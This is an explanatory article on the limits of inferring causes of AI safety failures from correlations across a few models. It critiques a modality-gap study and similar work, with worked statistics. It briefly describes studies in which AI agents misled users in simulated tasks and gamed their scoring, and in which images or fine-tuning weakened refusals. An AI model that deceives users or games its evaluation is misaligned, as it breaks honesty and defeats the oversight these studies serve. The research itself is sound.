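# Inferring the causes of AI safety failures from correlations across a few models

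## What is being measured, and what a causal claim adds

Safety researchers want to know why some language models give harmful answers more often than others. One common approach is to compute a number from each model's internal activity, count how often each model misbehaves on the same set of test prompts, and check whether models with higher numbers misbehave more often. If they do, the internal number starts to look like a cause of the misbehaviour and like something worth changing.

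An invented example with five models shows the reasoning:

| Model | Internal measurement | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 10% |
| B | 2.0 | 18% |
| C | 3.0 | 15% |
| D | 4.0 | 30% |
| E | 5.0 | 32% |

The best-fitting straight line through these points rises by 5.6 percentage points for every unit of the internal measurement. The researchers measured five models as they found them and did not change the internal measurement in any of them. To say that reducing it would lower the unsafe rate, for example by some 22 points if model E went from 5.0 to 1.0, is to predict the result of an experiment they did not run. Published work sometimes also moves from a correlation to a causal claim. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, found that unsafe rates rose with the distance between image and text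 representations in a handful of vision-language models (models that accept images as well as text), and called reducing that distance essential for safety before testing the idea by training.

### The unsafe rate

Yang and colleagues define the unsafe rate as

$$\text{Unsafe rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{J(y_i) = \text{True}\}$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $y_i$ is the model's response to prompt $i$, and $J$ is the judge, usually another AI model, which returns True if it classes a response as harmful. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ converts True to 1 and False to 0, so the formula gives the fraction of responses judged harmful. The judge in this case was Beaver-dam-7B, which was trained on BeaverTails, a dataset of human labels. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports that the annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labeled it safe only if it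 posed no risk in any of them.

Because the judge makes mistakes, the measured rate can differ from the true one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out by how much. If a model's true rate is $\alpha$, the judge's measured rate will on average be

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Take two models that both truly fail half the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge catches 76% of one model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, it reports a rate of 0.46. If the figures for the other model are 90% and 30%, it reports 0.60. In the table above, a 14-point difference like that would pass for a finding.

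*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reason to worry about how often judges err this unevenly. It compares human ratings of 6,642 responses from four open models with the verdicts of automated judges. On plain harmful requests, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for Gemma-27B. The humans saw only responses that a different automated judge had already flagged, so the sample leaves out the easy refusals. This partly explains the low accuracy, but the difference between models is harder to explain this way.

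The measured failure rate also depends on the choice of prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. The number of responses drawn per prompt matters too. If researchers draw 392 responses to a prompt and count a failure when any one of them is harmful, a prompt with a 1% chance of failure per response will count as a failure 98% of the time. A model can also get a low failure rate by giving harmless replies to questions it did not understand. *MSTS* (2025), a safety test suite for vision-language models, counts such replies separately as "safe by accident".

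### Measurements inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of them, called activations. Activations change with the prompt, unlike the model's weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Each list of activations can be thought of as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number.

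A representation metric summarizes a model's activations as one number. For example, a vision-language model converts an image into tokens, and a metric can measure how far these lie from the text tokens. One measure that Yang and colleagues use is the squared distance between an image token and a text token, averaged over all such pairs. Using another layer, other prompts or another notion of distance would give another number, and might rank the models differently.

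A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a language model's activations. Researchers train it on activations with known labels, such as those from honest and deceptive reports. The usual method, logistic regression, finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for deceptive reports and low for honest ones. Training the probe does not change the language model. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents through simulated everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or cleaning up an inbox. A language model labelled the runs in which the agent's report misled the user, and the researchers trained probes to recognise those runs.

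The probe for outright false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most false claims when few false alarms are allowed. With the threshold set so that only 1% of innocent turns triggered it, this probe caught 18.9% of the runs with false claims.

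The score also depends on how researchers build the probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which the choice of training instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in how well deception probes performed. If a comparison of models uses AUROC as the internal measurement, some of the difference between models may come from how well one way of building the probe suits each of them.

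### Correlation coefficients

The Pearson coefficient measures how close a set of points lies to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\text{cov}(x,y)}{s_x\, s_y}$$

For each model, $x$ is the internal measurement and $y$ is the unsafe rate. The covariance, $\text{cov}(x,y)$, is found by multiplying how far $x$ and $y$ are above or below their averages, then averaging these products across the models. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations $s_x$ and $s_y$, which measure how widely each quantity spreads around its average, gives the correlation coefficient, which lies between −1 and 1. It is 0.92 for the five invented models. The Spearman coefficient is the same calculation with every value replaced by its rank. It is 0.90 here because only models B and C are out of order.

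Pearson's coefficient understates relationships that curve. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, a medical paper, shows points on a curve that always rises, yet their Pearson's coefficient is only 0.78, where Spearman's would be 1. A single outlier can also inflate Pearson's coefficient. Saccenti (2023), in *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed*, added one distant point to 100 points with almost no correlation. Moving that point further away raised Pearson's coefficient but hardly changed Spearman's. Adding several such outliers raised Spearman's as well.

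Neither coefficient has a direction, so swapping the two columns gives the same result. They also don't measure how steep the line is, so an unsafe rate that rises from 10% to 11% can correlate as strongly as one that triples. Both are calculated as if every point were exact and independent of the others, even if the judge makes more errors on one model than on another or two of the models come from the same developer.

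### Four ways a correlation can arise

The simplest explanation of a correlation between A and B is that A causes B. In *MSTS*, the vision-language model MiniCPM-2.6 gave unsafe responses to 7.3% of prompts that combined text with an image, and to 2.5% of text-only prompts written to mean the same. Because the model was the same and the meaning nearly the same, the form of the prompt is the likely cause of the difference. Images presumably have this effect by changing something in the model's activations. A variable that transmits an effect is called a mediator, and mediation analysis tries to measure how much of the effect passes through it.

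Causation can also run in the opposite direction, from B to A. Zhang and colleagues fed finished transcripts to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained their probes on its activations rather than on those of the agents that misled their users. GLM-4.7-Flash's activations cannot have caused the deception, because the deception had already happened and had produced the text that the model was processing. A similar dependence appears in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which studies agents that game their scoring instead of doing the task. Its detector scored 0.947 on full records of the agents' runs and 0.621 after the researchers removed the reasoning written during the run.

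Two things can also be correlated because something else, called a confounder, causes both. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from inside a model. The activations at one layer may accurately predict whether the model will refuse a request but have no influence on the refusal, because an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both. Between models, the obvious candidates for confounders are things developers do. A developer that puts little effort into safety training may also put little into connecting the image encoder, and its models will then show a large modality gap and a high unsafe rate even if neither affects the other.

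The way researchers choose their sample can also create or exaggerate a correlation. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an order from an apparent authority leads to less deception when it arrives later in a task. They took 24 tasks on which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user with the order present from the start, and reran them with the order delayed. Deception fell from 24 of 24 to 12 of 23 when the order came two turns in. But a task entered the sample only if it had ended in deception, so the starting rate had to be 100%. Agents vary from run to run, so some of the drop would have appeared even if the delay did nothing, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Selection can also distort comparisons of models. If developers released only models that were either very capable or very safe, capability and safety would be negatively correlated among released models, whatever their relation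 among unreleased ones.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who shaped the modern theory of causal inference, sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns which things occur together, intervention concerns what happens if somebody changes something, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes association as seeing and intervention as doing. Joshi and colleagues apply all three levels to the refusal of harmful requests.

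At the level of association, researchers record whether a model refuses each prompt ($y=1$) or complies ($y=0$), along with a representation $h$ from one layer. If knowing $h$ changes the odds of refusal, so that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, then refusal is decodable from that layer. But the layer may not compute refusal, and the model may not use the information at all. Joshi and colleagues give the example of BERT, an early language model. A probe could identify a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy, but BERT predicted words almost as well after researchers removed the information that such probes rely on.

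To intervene on $h$, a researcher overwrites it with a chosen value $\tilde{h}$ while the model runs and lets the rest of the computation proceed. In Pearl's notation, this is $do(h := \tilde{h})$. If $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ differs from the ordinary refusal rate $p(y)$, intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. A confounder can't explain the difference, because the researcher set the new value independently of anything earlier in the model. But the layer may be one of several routes to refusal, and the effect may not hold for untested jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

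When a jailbreak has worked on a particular prompt, the counterfactual question is what change in the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer holds only for that run. To find it, researchers need to be able to overwrite activations, and they also need a structural model, which specifies how each variable depends on the others and what to hold fixed while changing one of them. Joshi and colleagues argue that most counterfactual claims about model internals are interventional results described in counterfactual language.

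Evidence at one level does not support a claim at the level above, but the literature often blurs the difference. In a pilot study of 50 papers on model internals, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of claims used wording that readers could take as stronger than the method allowed. Treating conventional phrases more leniently lowered the figure to 47%. The raters were language models that agreed with one another only moderately, so the result is only precise enough to say "about half".

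### The estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study aims to learn, as distinct from the estimate that its data happen to yield. For the five invented models, the correlation estimates how closely the internal measurement $M$ and the unsafe rate $U$ go together among models of this sort. The sentence about reducing $M$ needs a different quantity:

$$E[U \mid do(M=5)] - E[U \mid do(M=1)]$$

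This is the average unsafe rate if somebody set $M$ to 5, minus the average if somebody set it to 1. The original claim is vague because "setting $M$ to 1" could describe several different actions, such as retraining part of the model or shifting its activations while it runs. Both could bring $M$ to the same value but have quite different effects on $U$, so the estimand has to specify the manipulation.

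It also has to be something we can determine from the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a question of identifiability, which means whether the available data determine the answer uniquely. The table of five models does not, because the same ten numbers could result if $M$ drives $U$ or if weak safety training drives both. Testing each model on a thousand more prompts would not distinguish between these explanations.

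### Inside one model and between models

"What drives unsafe behaviour?" can mean why a given model answers one harmful prompt and refuses the next, or why one model has a higher unsafe rate than another. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* recounts how the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the same distinction for disease, between why a particular person falls ill and why one population has more illness than another. The two questions can have different answers. Suppose every model in a study relies on the same internal signal to refuse, and the signal works equally well in all of them. The signal determines each refusal, but it can't explain why unsafe rates differ between models. The amount of safety training might explain the whole difference in rates, but it is fixed for any finished model, so it can't explain why that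 model refused prompt 13 after answering prompt 12.

A simulation by Saccenti shows what happens when an analysis mixes the two. He drew two sets of 100 observations, one centred on 40 for both $x$ and $y$ and the other centred on 43. Within the sets the correlations were 0.01 and 0.08. Merged, they gave 0.76. Now read each set as one model, each observation as a prompt, $x$ as an internal measurement and $y$ as a harmfulness score. Within either model the measurement tells us nothing about which prompts go wrong, and the pooled data show a strong relation all the same. The algebra accounts for it. The covariance of the merged data contains a term proportional to

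$$\frac{nm}{n+m}(\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2)(\bar{y}_1-\bar{y}_2)$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the sizes of the two sets, and this depends only on how far apart their averages lie. The reverse can happen too: in another simulation, two sets with correlations of 0.72 each gave 0.20 when merged.

Comparing whole models has the same difficulty, because models also come in groups. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) computed a number called Alpha from the weights of each of about 150 image-recognition networks. On one of the contest's two tasks, Alpha fell as accuracy rose within every group of networks with the same number of layers, but it rose with accuracy when all the groups were pooled. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Anyone who raised Alpha because of the pooled trend would have been going against the trend in every group of comparable networks.

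## Correlations across released models: the modality-gap study and others like it

Yang and colleagues also compared whole models, so their central result is a cross-model correlation. The distance they measured between images and text arises from how developers attach vision to a language model.

### How a vision-language model processes an image

Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers. A projector, a much smaller network, converts these into tokens like those the language model receives for words. The language model then processes the image and text tokens as one sequence to produce the answer. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model that safety researchers often use, the projector has two layers and supplies 576 tokens per image.

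Developers usually start from a language model that already refuses harmful requests in text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, they feed in images with captions and adjust only the projector. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\log P_\Theta\left(X_a \mid f_W(H_v)\right)$$

where $H_v$ is the encoder's output for an image, $f_W$ is the projector, and $P_\Theta$ is the probability that the language model assigns to the correct caption $X_a$. The loss falls as the caption becomes more probable. Nothing in the formula requires image tokens to resemble text tokens, so long as the language model can get the caption out of them. In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers train on questions and instructions about images, and the language model changes too. Some versions of LLaVA use LoRA for this stage, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves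 the original ones alone.

Image tokens can end up far from text tokens, a separation called the modality gap. In LLaVA-7B-LoRA, Yang and colleagues found that distances between image and text tokens were more than 30 times as large as distances among text tokens.

### Why images weaken refusals

Adding even a blank image can make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. *VLM-GUARD* (2025) reports a test of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 100 harmful instructions. The model gave harmful answers to 15% of them as text alone and to 34% when each came with a blank image. A blank image has no content that could persuade or mislead the model, so the effect must come from the presence of image tokens.

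A common explanation is that image tokens shift the language model's activations into regions that its safety training, which used only text, hardly covered, so the model becomes worse at separating harmful from harmless requests. Plots of LLaVA's activations fit this explanation. Harmful and harmless requests formed two largely distinct groups when there was no image, but adding a blank image blurred the groups together.

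*VLM-GUARD* attributes the loss of safety to the modality gap, and Yang and colleagues cite two papers from 2024 for the same hypothesis. But a test on one model provides little evidence about the gap itself. Adding a blank image introduces tokens that lie far from text, but it also lengthens the prompt by hundreds of tokens and puts the model into a mode it learned during fine-tuning. Any of these could account for the rise in harmful answers from 15% to 34%. *VLM-GUARD* proposes a defence that shifts activations to make refusal more likely. Its success doesn't establish that the gap is the cause either, because it cut harmful answers from 34% to 6% with the blank image but also from 15% to 4% without any image, where there was no gap to correct.

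If the modality gap causes safety failures, models with larger gaps should be less safe, other things being equal. Yang and colleagues set out to compare models to see whether this holds, a question they say nobody had studied.

### The Modality Integration Rate

To measure the gap they used the Modality Integration Rate, or MIR, which they took from earlier work:

$$\text{MIR} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{FID}\left(\omega(\alpha_k f_k^v),\ \omega(\alpha_k f_k^t)\right)$$

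Here $f_k^v$ and $f_k^t$ are the activations of the image tokens and the text tokens at layer $k$, and $K$ is the number of layers. The factor $\alpha_k$ rescales each layer so that its text tokens have an average length of 1, treating each token as an arrow from the origin. Image tokens get the same factor, so if they are longer than text tokens they stay longer. The function $\omega$ discards outliers. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, then measures how far apart the two clouds of points are:

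$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_v - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_v + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_v \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the average image token $\mu_v$ and the average text token $\mu_t$. The second compares the covariance matrices $\Sigma_v$ and $\Sigma_t$, which describe how widely and in which directions each set of tokens spreads. (Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.) If each token were a single number, the expression would reduce to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For image tokens with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 and text tokens with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, it would equal $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$.

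FID compares the overall distributions of image and text representations, so a low MIR doesn't guarantee that a picture of a dog lies near the word "dog". MIR also sums the gap across layers instead of averaging it, so a model with more layers scores higher for the same gap per layer. This matters when comparing models of different sizes.

### The comparison and its results

The harmful prompts came from HADES, a benchmark of 750 requests in five categories. The benchmark's creators paired each request with a picture they found by searching Google for a keyword from the request, and they checked the picture's relevance with an image-matching model. Yang and colleagues ran the prompts through each vision-language model and had Beaver-dam-7B judge the answers. To save computation, they calculated MIR on only 100 randomly chosen image-prompt pairs.

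They measured the gap twice, after pretraining and again after fine-tuning. They measured the unsafe rate only after fine-tuning, because a model that has only been through pretraining can't respond meaningfully to requests. This gave three correlations:

| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gap after fine-tuning and unsafe rate | 0.71 |
| Gap after pretraining and unsafe rate | 0.78 |
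| Gap after pretraining and gap after fine-tuning | 0.93 |

The modality-gap study doesn't specify whether its coefficients are Pearson or Spearman. The unsafe rate correlated slightly more strongly with the earlier gap (0.78) than with the gap the model had when it answered the prompts (0.71). If the gap directly affected the answers, one would expect the reverse, but with so few models the difference means little.

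It is also unclear which models the coefficients cover. Yang and colleagues write that they analysed five but name four: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B-LoRA, ShareGPT4V and MiniGPT-4. Their appendix lists MIR values for a different set:

| Model | MIR after pretraining | MIR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-13B | 2.69 | 2.71 |
| LLaVA-13B-LoRA | 2.69 | 2.80 |
| LLaVA-7B | 3.35 | 3.09 |
| LLaVA-7B-LoRA | 3.35 | 3.81 |
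| ShareGPT4V | 2.48 | 2.53 |
| "US" | 2.27 | 1.85 |

MiniGPT-4 is missing, two larger LLaVA models have been added, and the paper doesn't explain "US". "US" is probably the authors' own model, which they trained to have a small gap. If it is among the plotted points, the correlation is not purely observational.

The third coefficient, 0.93, relates the two columns of this table, so readers can try to reproduce it. Pearson's coefficient is 0.86 for the first five rows and 0.90 for all six. Spearman's is 0.95 for the first five and 0.97 for all six. None of these matches the published figure, which probably covers a different set of models. The paper reports too few unsafe rates to check the other two coefficients, 0.71 and 0.78, in the same way.

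Whatever the exact list of models, it contains little variety. Four of the six rows are versions of LLaVA-1.5, and ShareGPT4V has the same architecture. Each LoRA model has the same pretraining gap as its full counterpart, presumably because both started from the same pretrained checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights). The first five rows therefore contain only three different pretraining gaps. The ShareGPT4V model also differs somewhat from the one its developers released. No pretrained checkpoint was public, so Yang and colleagues trained their own on a quarter of the original data.

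They also write that models with a larger MIR "consistently generate more unsafe outputs". That claim is doubtful if "US" is their own version of LLaVA-7B-LoRA. That model gave unsafe answers to 52.0% of the HADES prompts with Google images, while ShareGPT4V, which has a larger gap, did so for 47.2%.

### From "correlated" to "essential"

The paper bases three claims about the modality gap on the same few plots, and each claim is stronger than the last. The abstract says the gap is "highly inversely correlated" with safety. The list of contributions calls the gap after pretraining "a key factor in safety degradation". By the end of the observational part, the paper describes reducing the gap as "essential for improving the safety alignment" of these models.

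"Key factor" suggests a cause, and "essential" implies the stronger claim that safety can't improve unless the gap shrinks. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show this, since a developer might get the same improvement by adding harmful image prompts to the safety training without shrinking the gap.

The timing rules out reverse causation, because a gap that exists after pretraining can't result from unsafe answers the model gives after fine-tuning. But the developer's choice of language model, data and training method comes before both and could affect both. Yang and colleagues later trained models with a smaller gap, which is a much better test of causation, and the correlation was a sensible reason to use computing time on it.

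### Similar comparisons of text-only models

Other researchers have compared internal measurements with unsafe behaviour across text-only language models, and the strength of their conclusions varies widely. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make some of the strongest claims in *DeepSight*, which presents a toolkit for safety testing. They measured the distance between a model's average activations on safe content and on harmful content. Mistral-Small-24B had a distance of only 1.89 and did badly on one safety benchmark. From this, they conclude that low separation "directly contributes to systematic failures in safety defense", and they recommend retraining such models to increase the separation.

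Yet the same toolkit gave Gemma-3-27B a distance of 2,998.57, and that model also had some weak results, which the study attributes to excessive separation. Both too little and too much separation could cause failures, but almost any pattern of results would fit that theory unless researchers specify the right amount in advance. Each explanation is based on one or two models, and the study reports no correlation coefficient. The distances may not be comparable across models either. A 1,500-fold difference between two models may largely reflect the overall size of their activations, an effect that the factor $\alpha_k$ in MIR is meant to remove.

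In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether a measurement taken before fine-tuning could show which models would lose their safety training most easily. Their score is high when harmful and harmless requests lie far apart in a model's later layers, along directions other than the one already linked to refusal. They then fine-tuned seven models on up to 200 harmless examples, a procedure known to weaken refusals, and tested them on 50 harmful prompts. After fine-tuning on 200 examples, six of the seven complied with every prompt. Gemma-2-9B, which had the lowest score, complied with 68% on average over three runs.

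The whole association comes from one model. Even if the score were unrelated to the outcome, the model that stood out would have had a one-in-seven chance of having the lowest score. Gemma also reached full compliance at some smaller doses, where the comparison would have shown no association. Lee and colleagues report no coefficient. They call the result an "endpoint association" and ask for controlled training comparisons to test it.

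The best evidence of this kind that a measurement tracks behaviour comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*. They worked with modified versions of three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, of the sort that users make by fine-tuning or merging. For each original model they computed a refusal direction at every layer $l$:

$$r_l = \mu_l^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_l^{\text{safe}}$$

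The researchers computed a direction by subtracting the original model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They then checked how closely a modified version's activations on harmful requests and jailbreaks still pointed in that direction. They converted the result into a score from 0 to 100 using the known unsafe rates of some other versions of the same model.

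Huang and colleagues tested the score on 18 versions they had not used to set it up, six from each family. It had a Pearson correlation of 0.934 and a Spearman correlation of 0.851 with the percentage of harmful requests that a version did not comply with. The score put 127 of the 153 pairs of versions in the right order. The versions used to set up the score included exceptions, such as a modified Gemma that was less aligned with the refusal direction than the original but complied with fewer harmful requests (7.6% against 23.0%). They recommend using the score to decide which models to test more fully, and write that where score and behaviour disagree, their measurements "do not identify the cause".

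In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied evaluation awareness, the capacity to distinguish being tested from being used, in 37 open models. They measured it in several ways, some based on the models' answers and some on their activations, and correlated the measures across models. Only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. Models that were better at labelling transcripts as tests or real use tended to be less resistant to changes in how a harmful request was framed, with a correlation of −0.79. Both of these measures were based on what the models wrote, not on their activations.

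Nayan and colleagues conclude that no single awareness score is a reliable proxy for safety in real use. Their full set of 15 correlations is also useful for judging other work. If they had published only the strongest one, it would have looked much like the modality-gap result, and readers of a study that reports only one coefficient can't tell how many others the researchers calculated.

### Prediction and screening

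A company that hosts thousands of modified models can't test them all thoroughly, so a quick score that picks out the worst ones would help even if what it measures doesn't cause their failures. Huang and colleagues compared the time needed to assess five new models. For versions of Llama, their score took about 15 minutes and ordinary testing took 48 minutes. For versions of Gemma, the score took under 7 minutes and ordinary testing took almost 9 hours. These figures leave out the time spent choosing layers by hand and measuring the unsafe rates used to set up the score, so the score saves time only for someone who assesses many related models.

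In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) did something similar without access to activations. They collected answers from 82 models by 24 providers and placed models with similar answers near each other on a map. They then predicted how often jailbreaks would succeed on a new model from the known rates of its neighbours on the map. They tested this on 79 of the models, repeatedly using 50 to make predictions for the other 29.

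Fifty prompts, instead of the full 2,622, were enough to pick out the most vulnerable quarter of models with an AUPRC of 0.94. This score combines the share of flagged models that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable models that get flagged. Perfect prediction gives 1, and guessing would give about 0.25 here. The 0.94 came from combining the map with the new model's own failure rate on the same 50 prompts, and the failure rate got most of the weight. The map helped most when there were five prompts or fewer.

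The map worked about as well when Helm and colleagues built it from harmless prompts as when they used a typical category of harmful ones. A model's answers to harmless questions do not make it vulnerable to jailbreaks. They presumably reflect who trained the model and how, which also affects its safety. A common cause of this kind makes the prediction work, but it also undermines any argument that one quantity produces the other.

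Such predictions hold only while new models resemble the old ones. If developers trained models to score well on a screening measure, they might raise the score without changing the behaviour it used to predict. A correlation is enough to justify using a score to choose which models to test, but training models to improve the score assumes that it has some influence on behaviour.

Correlations can also suggest what to test next. In a ranking of 16 models by Lee and colleagues, the four with the highest fragility scores had all gone through Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the four belong to the Mistral family, so the training method may not be the cause. They treat the pattern as a reason to run an experiment that varies the training method while keeping the starting model fixed.

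### When correlation predicts and intervention misleads

Some researchers argue that the study of model internals puts too much weight on causal tests. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small models to classify strings of brackets and found that they could predict the models' behaviour on new kinds of string just by observing the models. A larger study by the same group, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), used 270 such models.

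Two rules fit the training strings. A model could accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or only those whose brackets were also properly nested. Every training string met both conditions or neither, so either rule would classify all of them correctly. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't properly nested. Some models accepted these strings and others rejected them.

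Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a model would follow by examining only how its attention heads processed ordinary strings. These heads determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In some models, certain heads gave distinctly more or less weight to the points where nesting broke down, and those models usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. This was true within the two-layer models and within the three-layer models, and the attention patterns improved predictions even when the researchers already knew each model's training settings.

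They then tried ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of a model to see what changes, by making the heads weight all earlier tokens equally. This erased the pattern. Accuracy under the nesting rule fell in models with heads that always gave more weight to the violations, but rose in models with heads whose focus depended on how the string ended. The presence of this second type of head had predicted well that a model followed the nesting rule, even though the heads made the model worse at following it. In a second task, where 79 models turned English statements into questions, a different attention pattern predicted which grammatical rule a model followed, but ablating it changed almost nothing.

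Relying on the correlation would have given correct predictions for most of these models, but strengthening the second type of head to promote nesting would probably have had the opposite effect. The predictions also rested on far more evidence than a comparison of released models usually does. Li and colleagues trained hundreds of models on tasks where they knew the possible rules, and they acknowledge that these conditions may not hold for models in real use.

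## What a correlation over five or ten models can show

Li and colleagues could compare 270 models because they trained the models themselves. Researchers who compare released models often have only five to ten, and unrelated quantities regularly look correlated in samples that small. If an internal measurement were unrelated to unsafe rates, a comparison of five models would still give a correlation coefficient above 0.4 or below −0.4 about half the time.

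### Confidence intervals and p-values

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. Here the true value is the correlation across the whole population of models from which the sample came. Adding and subtracting a fixed margin doesn't work for a correlation coefficient, because it can't go above 1 and its errors become lopsided near that limit. The statistician Ronald Fisher dealt with this by converting the coefficient to another scale:

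$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

On this scale the errors roughly follow a bell curve, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ models. For the modality-gap study's coefficient of 0.71, with five models, the steps are:

1. Convert the coefficient: $z = \frac{1}{2}\ln(1.71/0.29) = 0.887$.
2. Find the standard error: $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.707$.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives −0.499 and 2.273.
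4. Convert both ends back with $r = (e^{2z}-1)/(e^{2z}+1)$, which gives −0.46 and 0.98.

So the data are compatible with an almost perfect relationship between the gap and unsafe behaviour, a moderate one in the opposite direction, or no relationship. Five models are too few to distinguish between these possibilities, so the result isn't evidence that the gap is harmless.

The p-value is the probability of getting a coefficient at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the true correlation is zero. The usual test calculates

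$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

and compares it with a t-distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. For 0.71 and five models, $t$ is 1.75 and the p-value is 0.18. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The last column of the table gives the smallest coefficient that reaches this threshold.

| Models | Interval for 0.71 | p-value | Interval for 0.78 | p-value | Smallest significant coefficient |
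|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.79 to 0.99 | 0.29 | −0.72 to above 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| 5 | −0.46 to 0.98 | 0.18 | −0.33 to 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 6 | −0.24 to 0.97 | 0.11 | −0.09 to 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.15 to 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.30 to 0.95 | 0.008 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.47 to 0.85 | below 0.001 | 0.58 to 0.89 | below 0.001 | 0.36 |

The row for four models matters because Yang and colleagues name only four of their five models. With five models, only one of their three correlation coefficients differs significantly from zero. It is the correlation of 0.93 between the gap after pretraining and the gap after fine-tuning (p = 0.02), which doesn't involve safety.

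These calculations assume that the models are independent draws from one population and that the two quantities follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. Neither assumption is safe. Researchers pick released models because they are popular or easy to run, and several share a language model. Unsafe rates can't follow a bell curve near 0% or 100%, and five points are too few to check the shape of a distribution. The standard error is also an approximation that works best in large samples. The real uncertainty is therefore probably greater than the intervals show.

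### Exact permutation tests

A permutation test does not rely on the bell curve. Researchers keep the internal measurements fixed, reassign the unsafe rates among the models in every possible order, and recalculate the coefficient each time. Every order would be equally likely if the two quantities were unrelated, so the p-value is the share of orders that give a coefficient at least as strong as the real one.

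Five models can be ranked in 120 orders. One order matches the ranking of the internal measurements perfectly and one reverses it, so a perfect match has a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. Four more orders differ from a perfect match only by swapping two neighbours, which gives a Spearman coefficient of 0.90. These four, their reversals and the two perfect orders make 10, so the p-value for 0.90 is 10/120, or 0.083. With five models, a rank correlation is therefore significant at the 0.05 level only if it is perfect. With four models it can never be significant, because even a perfect match has a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083.

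A researcher could call the correlation across the five invented models in the first table significant, borderline or not significant, depending on the test. The Pearson coefficient of 0.92 has a p-value of 0.025 by the t-test and 0.05 by the permutation test. The Spearman coefficient of 0.90 has a p-value of 0.083 by the permutation test.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable language models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow quickly and may then suddenly fall, such as infections in an epidemic. Its main comparisons cover 26 to 29 models, but it also reports exact tests on the models of single developers. The correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.80 among ten OpenAI models (p = 0.008) and −0.82 among five Anthropic models (p = 0.13).

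The smallest p-value possible with five models is 0.017, as Merrill and colleagues say in their methods section. Two of the five Anthropic models tie on capability, which raises the minimum to 4/120, or 0.033. The p-value was 0.13 because 16 of the 120 possible orders give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one. Merrill and colleagues are therefore wrong to call 0.13 the "natural floor" for five models. The correlation among the Anthropic models is in the same direction as the correlation among the others, but it adds little evidence by itself.

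### Leaving models out and resampling them

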